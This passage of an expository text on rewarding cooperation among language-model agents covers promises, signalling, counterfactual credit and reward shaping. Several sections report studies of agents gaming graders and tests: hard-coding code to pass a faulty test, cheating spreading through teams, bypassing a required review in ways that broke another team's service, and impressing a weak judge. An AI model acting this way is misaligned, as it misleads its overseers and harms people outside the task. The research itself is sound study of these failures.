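If k is greater than c, an agent that has made a promise does best by keeping it. The promise is then self-committing, not cheap talk. Enforceable contracts rely on the same principle.

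But an agent can also avoid the penalty by promising less. Suppose the reward for a promise, p, is 0.5 and the penalty for breaking it, k, is 2. If an easy job takes effort worth 0.2, promising and helping earns 0.3, so the agent does it. If a hard job takes effort worth 1, promising and helping earns −0.5 and breaking the promise earns −1.5, so the agent stays silent and earns 0. It keeps every promise it makes but never does a hard job. To change this, the designer would have to raise p above 1, so that the reward for promising exceeds the effort of helping.

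If agents are scored on the share of promises they keep, they can raise their score by promising less. An agent that promises two jobs out of ten and does both gets 100%. One that promises all ten and does eight gets 80%, although its partner receives four times as much help. Agents can also protect their score with vague wording. A promise like "I'll look into the March refunds" is hard to break, since almost anything counts as looking into them.

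Rewarding strict consistency can even make an agent less cooperative. In the fishing scenario, the agent would earn a reward for catching the two fish it had announced, even though doing so would destroy the lake. A designer could instead let agents withdraw promises when circumstances change. But an agent could then promise freely and withdraw whenever helping became burdensome, so the grader would have to check what had changed and whether the partner still had time to adjust.

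### When free signals support cooperation

Free signals can still help agents cooperate in a social dilemma if agents respond to them in the right setting. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) simulated a population whose members can signal an intention to cooperate before each donation game, and compared four strategies.

| Strategy | Signals? | Helps? | Pays to deliberate? |
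|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Yes | Always | No |
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Only if the partner signals | Yes |
| False signaller | Yes | Never | Yes |
| Open defector | No | Never | No |

Players tend to copy others who earn more. When anyone can meet anyone and players respond strongly to differences in payoff, cooperation doesn't last. False signallers take over if deliberating doesn't reduce a player's payoff, and open defectors usually take over if it does.

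The result changes when players live on a grid and interact only with their four neighbours. Conditional cooperators can displace open defectors, because they help one another and refuse to help anyone who doesn't signal. Unconditional cooperators then displace the conditional ones, since they get the same benefits without giving up any payoff to deliberate. Open defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators, and the cycle starts again, so no strategy takes over permanently and cooperation survives. When the dilemma is weak, some cooperation survives on the grid even without useful signals, because cooperators form clusters.

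False signallers can disrupt this cycle by exploiting conditional cooperators. The outcome depends on how much deliberation reduces payoffs, on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1. When the dilemma strength c/(b − c) is 0.2, unconditional cooperators die out if the reduction is 0.1. If the reduction is 0.2, false signallers die out instead, and both kinds of cooperator survive alongside open defectors. If it is above about 0.27, open defectors dominate.

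*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to all eight combinations of signalling and responding. Cooperation was then common up to a dilemma strength of about 0.3, roughly twice the limit with four strategies. One reason was an unexpected strategy that never signals and helps only partners who are also silent. So a costless signal can support cooperation even when some cooperators don't use it. The donation game used so far has a strength of 0.5, well outside this range. At the same cost, its benefit would have to be at least 4.3 instead of 3 to fall within it.

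In these models, open defectors can displace false signallers because deliberating lowers the false signallers' payoff, a loss that open defectors avoid. A grader could remove this disadvantage by giving a bonus for signalling equal to the lost payoff. This is a prediction by analogy, since the simulated players copy their neighbours and have no grader, but it suggests that rewarding the signal could remove one of the conditions that made it useful.

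### What a grader needs to record

To score a promise as evidence of cooperation, a grader needs to know more than whether the agent made it or even kept it.

| Record | In the sales project | Why the grader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | All cleaned March records, in the shared folder by four | Almost any act could satisfy a vaguer promise |
| Temptation | Two hours of work the agent could spend on its own task | Keeping an easy promise reveals little about disposition |
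| Later act | An upload at 3:50 with half the records still uncleaned | The agent may keep only part of the promise |
| Reliance | The partner turned down another agent's offer to clean the file | A broken promise does more harm if the partner planned around it |

When the payoffs are known, Shi and colleagues calculate the temptation as the most the agent could earn from any action minus what it would earn by keeping its promise, assuming everyone else does what they announced. The temptation is 1 in the donation game if both players have promised to help, and 0 in the file-format game if both have announced the same format. A grader should also record what the agent didn't promise, or an agent that promises only easy jobs will still look reliable.

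Reliance is the hardest of these to measure because the grader has to estimate what the partner would have done without the promise. The grader can use when the agent withdraws its promise as a clue. If the agent withdraws at noon, the partner may still be able to accept the other offer, but if it says nothing until four, the partner has lost the afternoon.

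## Rule-following steps in teams of agents

A fixed rule can easily check whether an agent completed a protocol step, but not whether the step achieved its purpose. The table gives four common steps, with examples from the sales project.

| Step | What a fixed rule records | Purpose | How the agent can miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a request | A reply within five minutes | The partner knows that someone has taken on the work | It replies "Got it" and never starts |
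| Reporting status | An update every hour | The partner can adjust its plans | It reports "in progress" all day while half the records are unreadable |
| Asking for review | A review request before each upload | Somebody catches errors | It uploads the file before the reviewer has opened it |
| Passing on a file | A file with the right name in the shared folder | The partner can start the analysis | It uploads an empty file |

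An agent can also achieve a step's purpose without taking the step. If it delivers clean records without acknowledging the request, the partner gets what it needs, but the omission still counts as a failure under the rule.

### Grading the handover

A grader that can inspect the work is more likely to tell a real handover from an empty one. In Li and colleagues' system, MAPPA, for example, a language model called the coach scores the actions of three agents from 0 to 10. On data-science tasks, the coach gets a list of the files that earlier agents saved, so it can check a claim like "all files saved" against the workspace.

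If the team produces no predictions, the coach assigns blame by set rules. The first agent is at fault if the processed test data is missing, and the second if the trained model is missing. If both files exist, the coach looks for a bug in the third agent's code. Under the scoring guide, an agent gets 8 or 9 if its code runs, its method is sound and all its required files are there. An agent whose code crashes because of someone else's failure gets only 2 or 3, so a blameless agent can still lose reward.

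Because the coach reads the code, it can find faults that a check for files would miss. In one training run, the first agent was preparing health records for predicting strokes. It calculated two new variables, but its code was in the wrong order, so neither would reach the next agent. The coach found the error and scored the action 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training on these scores raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 5.0 to 17.5 percentage points on AIME problems and by 7.8 to 17.2 points on a slightly easier competition. On the data-science tasks, the success rate rose by 16.7 points after 11 passes through the training set, which amounted to four more successes in 24 attempts. These figures come from single training runs and from whichever checkpoint did best on the test problems, so they probably overstate the method's benefit a little.

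Further training on the data-science tasks had mixed results. Some of these tasks involved predicting a category (classification), and others involved predicting a number (regression).

| | Before training | After 11 passes | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification success | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Regression success | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| First agent's average coach score | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |

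Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression, but they did not test this. The coach scored the first agent 1.15 points higher on regression than on classification before training, and 1.67 points higher by the end. The agents couldn't choose to do more regression tasks. But because MAPPA compares each action with an average across the whole batch, generous scores for regression could reinforce mediocre regression work and discourage decent classification work.

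Another possible explanation is that the agents may have deserved some of the higher scores, since they did better on regression from the start. The coach's preference also shrank for the third agent, from 1.80 points to 0.77. Classification success fell only from 9 to 7 of 16 attempts, which could easily be chance. Repeating the training with scores adjusted separately for each type of task would be a good test.

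Between the 11th and 21st passes, the first agent's coach score rose while the team's overall success fell from 66.7% to 58.3%. Li and colleagues warn that this could become a serious problem in larger teams, and recommend tracking other behaviour during training, such as response length and tool use. Their own agents had little opportunity for step inflation because each was limited to two to five turns on a data-science task.

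### Effort that nobody sees

The coach could look for a missing file because it knew which files to expect. Other useful work is harder to notice when it doesn't happen. If the cleaning agent sends no warning about the March records, its partner can't tell whether the agent checked them and found nothing wrong or never looked.

Economists call the problem of effort that others can't observe moral hazard. Malenfant builds on a 1982 model by Bengt Holmström, who also co-developed the multitask model. Suppose an agent's effort adds ΔY to the team's output and costs the agent κ. The effort is worthwhile for the team if ΔY > κ. But an agent that receives only a share α of the output gains from it only if

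αΔY > κ.

If two partners split their output equally, a check that adds 1 to the output and takes 0.6 from the agent that does it benefits the team but leaves that agent 0.1 worse off.

In Malenfant's game, each agent can either query for a warning that only its partner needs or answer a question of its own. Nobody sees who made a query, and the warnings are anonymous. The table gives the payoffs at the usual query price of 0.10, with A's payoff first, assuming that agents pass on what they learn and use the warnings they receive.

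| | B queries | B answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| **A queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **A answers its own question** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, in which A should query only if it is at least 90% sure that B will too. When the price is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a social dilemma. At 0.20, for example, two agents that query get 0.45 each, but either could get 0.50 by leaving the querying to the other.

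In the full game, GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 70.0% of the time at a price of 0.30. Malenfant also tested it with scripted partners and varied its share of the team's reward. Sol queried in none of 405 decisions when querying left it 0.05 worse off, although the team would have benefited, and in all 405 when querying left it 0.05 better off. The instructions in this test asked models to pursue their own payoff, so Sol may simply have been following them. Even so, its high query rate in the full game was poor evidence that it would help at its own expense.

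A query also helps the team only if the agent passes on what it learned and its partner uses it. Malenfant trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to imitate scripted examples of this whole sequence. Its query rate rose from 0.4% to 74.5%, which would count as a large improvement under a grader that counted queries. But useful information reached the partner's decision only 6.0% of the time, and the team succeeded in 0.7% of episodes.

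The most likely explanation is that the model was too weak to learn the later steps. It was trained to imitate examples, so it had no reward to game, and the same training raised the larger SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9% to 64.7%. But the result shows that a query count can be a poor measure of the help it is supposed to indicate.

Measuring whether the partner's choice agrees with the warning is better but still imperfect. Malenfant scripted agents to query, post correct warnings and then ignore them. In one version of the game, these agents got full marks for using the information because the option they would have picked anyway was safe. A grader can avoid this mistake by estimating what would have happened without the warning, which is the idea behind counterfactual credit.

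### Visible approval

Agents may also behave differently when they know how their work gets approved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write special code to get around the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the test.

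Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. The difference could come from being in a team or from the team instructions, which included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. A later experiment tested these two factors separately.

| Setting | Acceptance sentence included? | Share that cheated |
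|---|---|---|
| Alone, first experiment | No | 7% |
| Team, first round | Yes | 33% (133 of 408) |
| Alone, later experiment | Yes | 44% (30 of 68) |
| Team with no earlier work to see, later experiment | No | 6% (4 of 68) |

The sentence accounts for the difference, even though it didn't permit cheating and the rule against cheating was still in the instructions. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a sign of what the system tolerates. The agents may also have taken the sentence as a description of the real goal. In the sales project, telling the cleaning agent that a job counts as finished once it ticks the status box might have a similar effect.

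Vaid prompted released models and did not train them. The experiment therefore shows that a statement about approval can change behaviour immediately, but not what happens when training rewards approved work. It also tested whether models obey a rule, so its results apply to helping a partner only by analogy.

Approval also affected how often agents cheated when they could see their teammates' code. After seeing a cheat that the team's record labelled "accepted", 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. But agents were also learning a working way to cheat from the code. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

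The procedure let honest agents report the faulty test, but their reports didn't necessarily influence other agents. When a cheat was already labelled "accepted", adding an honest agent's report to the shared record only reduced the number of agents who copied the cheat from 81 to 78 out of 84. Warnings in the team chat worked much better if they came before approval. After a chat warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% did if the record labelled it "accepted".

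Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

### When training teaches the cheat

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, rewarded coding agents for passing automated tests, and the agents learned to cheat by passing them without solving the problems. They then put these agents in teams with models that had not been through this training. After seeing five submissions by one trained agent on other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 73.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 0.2%.

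Whether cheating spreads further depends partly on how often agents can solve the task honestly. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed. Let θ be the chance that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u the chance that it solves the problem honestly when it sees none. While cheats are rare, Hu and colleagues show that each round multiplies their share of passing submissions by about

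R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 1.25 if agents can solve 40% of the problems, so cheating grows. If they can solve 80%, R is about 0.63 and cheating dies out because honest solutions displace dishonest ones.

A record of passing tests can also mislead whoever assigns or reviews the work. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, several of the models that assigned tasks chose the cheating agent more often than an otherwise identical agent that didn't cheat. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but most of these reviewers accepted more cheats when told that the code had passed the tests. Strict reviewers that accepted almost no cheats also rejected some genuine work.

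### Helping by skipping the procedure

Agents can also help one another by breaking rules. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied agents that did this by bypassing a review. Two agents had separate tasks in a shared code repository, and each owned some of the files. If one needed a change to the other's file, it was supposed to ask a reviewer. The reviewer then became unavailable. The file's owner could still make the change, but skipping the review broke the intended procedure.

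Choudhury and colleagues call such a change a favour. Owners had no incentive to do favours, yet at least one occurred in 58.8% of runs in small artificial repositories and in 95% of runs based on real software projects. In the artificial repositories, 52.2% of the favours came from owners who had noticed a request addressed only to the reviewer and acted on their own initiative.

In some tasks, the obvious way to do the favour would break an absent team's service, although a safe alternative always existed. Across the four models tested, 43.7% of favours in these tasks broke the service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe alternative, while the other three models broke the service in 25% to 75% of their favours.

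Owners seldom refused outright. On 19.4% of tasks in the artificial repositories, they approved the change in words but didn't make it. This follows the procedure, which requires owners to approve a change and leave the reviewer to make it, but a grader could easily mistake it for performative cooperation.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried stricter instructions with GPT-6 Luna, measuring the results on tasks where the reviewer was unavailable.

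| Instruction | Tasks with a favour | Requesters that completed their task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 61% |
| Edit only files needed for your own task | 0% | 0% |

The second instruction stopped agents from asking each other for favours, but owners kept volunteering them, and the harm rate hardly changed. The third instruction ended the favours, which made it impossible to finish the requester's task. A grader that scored only rule-following would give the third group the highest score, while one that scored only help to the partner would rate the first group highest and leave the absent team out of the score.

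Owners also did fewer favours when they had fewer turns for their own work. They normally had 15 turns per task. With 8 turns, favours fell from 86% of tasks to 43%, and with 4 turns they disappeared. Owners could still have helped within four turns, since the rate rose to 87% when they were told to. Without that instruction, they apparently put their own tasks first.

Feedback about consequences made agents' help safer without reducing it. Choudhury and colleagues told agents which of their earlier edits had broken another team's tests, in runs where the obvious change would cause harm in every task. The share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the share of tasks with a favour rose from 77.5% to 87.0%.

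## Rewards tied to what a step does for others

In Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, the feedback that made agents' favours safer only provided information. A designer can also include a step's consequences in the reward, so that the cleaning agent gets more reward for a message that helps its partner than for one that only sounds helpful.

### Credit in proportion to the result

The simplest way to do this is outcome gating, which multiplies the reward for a step by the score for the final result:

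r = B · g · R,

where B is the bonus, g is the grader's score for the step and R is the score for the result, both between 0 and 1. If the day ends without an analysis, R is zero and the cleaning agent's six courteous updates earn nothing. Adding the two scores wouldn't have this effect, because the updates would still earn their points when R is zero.

Gating changes the earlier comparison between helping and promising. Suppose the project succeeds with probability p₁ if the agent helps and p₀ if it only promises to. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the project's success, training favours help only if

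B(d·p₁ − f·p₀) > c.

The table uses the earlier unfavourable case, with B = 2, c = 1, d = 0.9 and f = 0.5.

| Situation | p₁ | p₀ | Helping earns | Promising earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | – | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The partner needs the file | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The partner can usually manage alone | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The project often fails for other reasons | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

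Gating works well when the partner depends on the help. If the partner is capable enough to succeed anyway, the agent can send promises and collect credit for the partner's work. Gating also makes rewards sparse again, since every step in a failed run earns zero.

The grader has to wait for the result, but waiting can improve its judgement. Yu and colleagues' reward for conversations has this gated form. Their agent reached a goal score of 7.81 when the labeller had read the whole conversation, compared with 6.69 when the labeller had read only the part so far.

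Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested a looser link between conduct and result, called SEPO, on mathematics problems. One agent, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning, and another, the Solver, gives the answer. A program scores the answer +1 or −1. Each agent then rates itself and its partner, and the ratings determine each agent's share w of the credit or blame:

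- If the answer is right: r = 1 + 0.2(w − w̄)
- If the answer is wrong: r = −1 − 0.2(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the agent's average share over several attempts at the same problem. A right answer always earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8, so two agents can't make a wrong answer earn as much as a right one by praising each other.

An agent that expects the answer to be right can still gain by overrating itself and underrating its partner. The 0.2 limit gives less protection than it seems to, because training compares attempts at the same problem. If all of them succeed, only the ratings distinguish them, and an algorithm that rescales those differences to a standard size would reinforce a flattering self-assessment as strongly as it usually reinforces a right answer.

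SEPO's results were mixed. With a small Qwen model, it scored 59.2% on a benchmark of 500 problems, compared with 57.8% when both agents received the team's reward. On a set of competition problems, it scored 35.0%, compared with 42.5% for the team reward. Each figure comes from a single run. The agents also had no reason to withhold help, so the results bear on cooperation only by analogy.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

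Potential-based shaping rewards progress before the result arrives. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which is a number for each situation s, such as the share of sales records that are already clean. Moving from situation s to situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Cleaning records raises the potential and earns reward. Spoiling them again lowers it and loses reward.

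To see what this does over a whole episode, add up the extra rewards for n steps, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

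With γ = 1, the cleaning agent's extra rewards look like this.

| Policy | First half of the records | Second half | End of the episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans everything | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Cleans half and stops | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gains reward as it makes progress and loses the same amount at the end. If the potential counted polite updates, the cleaning agent would likewise earn six points for six updates and lose six points when the episode ended, so it couldn't gain by sending them.

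Ordinary bonuses have no such repayment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to bonuses that weren't potential-based. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time milestone bonus may change which course of action an agent prefers. A bonus for every step is worse because it can encourage the agent to delay finishing.

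*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that, when episodes have a finite length, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every final situation. Otherwise, an agent that cleaned all the records but never sent them could keep the reward it got for cleaning them. The potential may change during training, but the later deduction has to account for the change, so a designer can't simply add bonuses that vary over time.

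The potential doesn't have to be accurate. If a gullible grader raises it whenever the agent claims to be making progress, the agent gets extra reward early, but later deductions cancel it. The agent also can't gain by repeating a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in a loop may earn a positive reward, but the discounted total for the episode stays the same.

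This robustness also prevents shaping from creating a cooperative disposition that the original reward wouldn't produce. In the donation game, an agent always earns 1 more by withholding help than by helping, and subtracting the same constant from both payoffs doesn't change that difference. If the original reward doesn't distinguish an agent that always helps from one that helps only when graded, the shaped reward doesn't either.

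Shaping can change how an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that certain learners make the same updates whether they receive the shaping rewards or start with the potential built into their estimates of each action's value. A good potential can therefore give an agent a head start, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad one can slow learning without limit by directing the agent away from useful situations.

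Wiewiora's result applies to learners that store a separate value for each action in each situation. Language models don't learn this way, and training usually stops well before they reach an optimal policy, so a head start could affect which habits they end up with. Their training methods also depart from the theorem. *TACO* (2026) scores the answer an agent would give at two points in its work and rewards the improvement, which is a potential difference with γ = 1. But it applies this reward to whole runs and rescales it within groups, so it claims only that the theorem supports the form of the reward. Without exact cancellation, an agent may be able to keep part of the reward it received in advance for what it said.

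### Removing a step to see what changes

Counterfactual credit instead measures how much worse the team would have done without a step. Suppose the sales project scores 0.8. Without the cleaned file, the partner would have used last month's copy, and the project would have scored 0.4.

| Step removed | Team's score with it | Team's score without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks so much for your patience!" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
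| Handing over the cleaned file | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The thank-you gets no credit because deleting it doesn't change the team's score, while deleting the file halves it. The grader doesn't need a list of cooperative markers or a judgment about politeness. The thank-you would have earned credit if it had made the partner work more carefully.

The idea is older than language-model agents. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, trace it to the difference rewards that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001:

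Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same, with agent i's action replaced by a default).

G is the team's score. A 2018 method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) replaced the single default with an average over everything the agent might have done. It estimated the value of each alternative with a critic, a network trained to predict the team's score. This works when an agent chooses among a few moves in a game, but nobody can list every message a language model might write.

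Counterfactual credit blocks a common form of free-riding. In the gated design, an agent still earned a share of the reward for success when its partner could have done the task alone. With counterfactual credit, the agent earns nothing in that case because the score would be the same without it.

The credits don't always add up to the team's improvement, though. If two agents each hand over a copy of the same cleaned file, removing either copy changes nothing, so neither agent gets credit. If one agent cleans the file and another uploads it, removing either step lowers the team's score by 0.4, so they receive 0.8 between them for an improvement of 0.4. Shapley values solve this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. With the two copies, each agent would get 0.2. But a team of ten has 1,024 possible subsets, and scoring them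 all would take far too many runs.

An agent may also earn more by making itself indispensable. Suppose the cleaning agent deletes last month's copy before handing over the new file. The team still scores 0.8, but it would now score zero without the handover, so the credit for the handover doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. An agent trained to maximise its total credit over the episode would gain by deleting the old copy. The designer can prevent this by comparing the team's score with what it would have scored if the agent had done nothing at all, including the deletion.

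### Replacing a message and running the team again

As in Lowe and colleagues' tests for listening, deleting a message can itself disturb the team. Chen and colleagues prove that deleting a message shifts the credit for every message the agent could have sent at that point by the same amount. Those messages are still ranked correctly, but comparisons between agents become unreliable, and extra runs don't remove the error.

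Their method, C3, replaces a message with others that the same agent might have written. It returns the team to the moment before the message, inserts each alternative, and lets the other agents continue to the end several times. With equal numbers of runs, the credit is

credit = average score after this message − average score after the alternatives.

Suppose the cleaning agent has three possible messages at four o'clock. Sending the file leads to an average score of 0.8, with or without thanks, and sending another promise leads to 0.4. Each message's credit is its score minus the average of the other two, so each message with the file gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the promise gets 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to send the file, but adding thanks earns no extra credit.

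These credits show which messages to reinforce, but they don't measure how cooperative an agent is. If the agent has learned to send the file every time, all its alternative messages contain the file, so they all get a credit of about zero. A persistently unhelpful agent could get a large positive credit the one time it helps.

Chen and colleagues trained a team of two agents on mathematics, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Reasoner writes a plan and the Actor writes the solution. For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four solutions for each plan. The two comparison methods used eight separate runs. One gave both agents the same score for the whole run, and the other used a critic to predict the value of each decision.

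| Training method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic (MAPPO) | 69.3% | 3.3% | 92.9% |
| Shared score (MAGRPO) | 74.5% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 93.4% |

These are averages over five training runs, so the lead on MATH500 is unlikely to be luck, but it may depend on the short limit of 512 tokens per message. In a second experiment with a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.26 points on average, compared with 1.17 for the critic method. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method, because it regenerated only the messages after each replacement.

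The credits were fairly accurate in this small team. Chen and colleagues made a reference ranking of alternative messages by running each one 16 times. C3's ranking from four runs had a correlation of 0.69 with that reference, only slightly below the 0.73 between two sets of 16 runs. A critic trained on C3's own data had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference.

A message's effect is harder to measure in longer chains. With four alternative opening messages and four runs of each, rankings of the messages from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent team, but only 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first message in that chain affected the result so little that random variation hid its effect. Even this number of alternatives and runs would take 160 partial runs per problem if applied to every agent in the chain. An early warning in a large project could be just as hard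 to credit, even if it occasionally prevents a disaster.

C3 also requires a complete record of everything that affects what happens next. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that without such a record, a text log may not even show whether a step helped or did harm. Suppose an agent sends a warning whenever the source data is corrupted, the log doesn't record the corruption, and the project always succeeds. The warnings may have saved the project. It's also possible that the project would have survived the corruption anyway, and that a warning sent when the data was intact would have ruined it. The log would be the same in both cases. A tester could find out which is true by restoring the project folder as well as the messages, but some effects can't be undone, such as a customer having read an email.

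Few researchers have trained teams this way. Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) covers 84 works collected up to May, and of these only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages. MAPPA's coach also traces a failure to the agent responsible, but it relies on its own judgement of the evidence.

### Removing a whole agent

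Li, Tian and colleagues tested a cheaper comparison, CCPO, with the same Thinker and Solver. The Solver answers each problem once with the Thinker's reasoning and once without it. The Thinker's credit is

Δ = R(together) − R(Solver alone).

The Thinker gets nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway, and negative credit if its reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. The Solver can't be scored the same way, because removing it would leave no answer, so it receives a mixture of the two scores.

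On MATH500, CCPO beat the shared reward for all four models in the main comparison, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Other results were mixed. On one set of competition problems, CCPO raised a small model's score from 20.0% to 35.0% but lowered a larger one's from 57.5% to 45.0%. With a different training algorithm and model, it did worse than the shared reward even on MATH500 (84.4% against 87.0%). The evidence that CCPO improves performance is weak, because Li, Tian and colleagues ran each configuration once and CCPO used additional scoring.

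They also removed the Thinker after training to check whether the Solver used its messages. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested, so the messages did help the Solver, which a grader could not learn just by reading them. But the agents in both CCPO and C3 shared the goal of a correct answer, so neither experiment shows what happens when helping lowers an agent's own payoff.

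### Counterfactual credit with a weak judge

A program could check the answers in those experiments. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project by Park at Stanford, studied what happens when the team's score comes from a judge that makes mistakes. Three 8-billion-parameter agents discussed a programming problem and submitted code. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model read the discussion and the code, then scored the team from 0 to 1 without seeing any test results.

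Park tried three ways of dividing this score among the agents. In the first, every agent received the whole score. In the second, the judge graded each agent separately. In the third, the counterfactual version, the system resampled one agent's contribution at a time, and that agent received the resulting change in the judge's score as its reward. Park then ran real tests on 50 problems that the agents hadn't trained on.

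| Reward | Judge's score | Code that passed | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score to every agent | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Separate grade for each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The difference is large, and each row averages five training runs. It is also surprising, because counterfactual credit still depends entirely on the judge, so an agent that impressed the judge with a confident summary would earn credit for it. One possible explanation, which Park didn't test, is that the agents' reassuring talk is redundant. If all three agents fill the discussion with it, replacing one agent's share hardly changes the judge's impression, so no agent earns much by adding more.

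The project used one pair of models and one type of task. Success on the held-out problems did not rise under any of the three rewards in the second half of training, so counterfactual credit seems to have limited the gaming without teaching the agents to write better code for new problems. The result is promising but needs repeating, particularly with agents that can gain by not helping each other.

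### Rewarding the act or the partner's payoff

In a social dilemma, a designer can reward the cooperative act itself. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) does this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs of the donation game with one point added to each.

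They compared a selfish reward with three that encode moral principles. The first is a penalty, ξ, for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. The second is the sum of the two players' payoffs. The third is the agent's own payoff, minus ξ if it defects against such a partner. The table shows what the agent earns if its partner cooperated in the previous round and cooperates again.

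| Reward | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 4 |
| Penalty only | 0 | −ξ |
| Own payoff with penalty | 3 | 4 − ξ |
| Both players' payoffs | 6 | 4 |

In that situation, an agent can't satisfy any of the three moral rewards by apologising or promising, since only the choice counts. The benefit to the partner, which was missing from the promise model, also enters the reward. If the agent earns its own payoff plus a fraction w of its partner's, helping pays in the donation game when

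w·b > c.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, any w above one third is enough.

Each moral reward has gaps. The penalty applies only after the partner has cooperated, so two agents that begin by defecting can keep defecting forever without being penalized. When the reward is the sum of both agents' payoffs, cooperating raises it by 2 whatever the partner does, so an agent trained on this reward has no reason to stop helping a partner that exploits it.

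Outside a game, someone also has to find out what the partner's payoff is. If the designer asks the partner how satisfied it is, the agent can earn reward by being charming or lowering its partner's expectations. A reward for two players' combined payoff also leaves out everyone else, such as the absent teams in Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, whose services broke because of some of the favours.

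Tennant and colleagues report that their agents learned the moral strategies, that moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy learned earlier, and that some of the strategies carried over to other simple games. They left the game unnamed and called the two choices "action1" and "action2" to stop the model from reciting what it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results are direct evidence that rewards can change how an agent acts in a social dilemma. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle.

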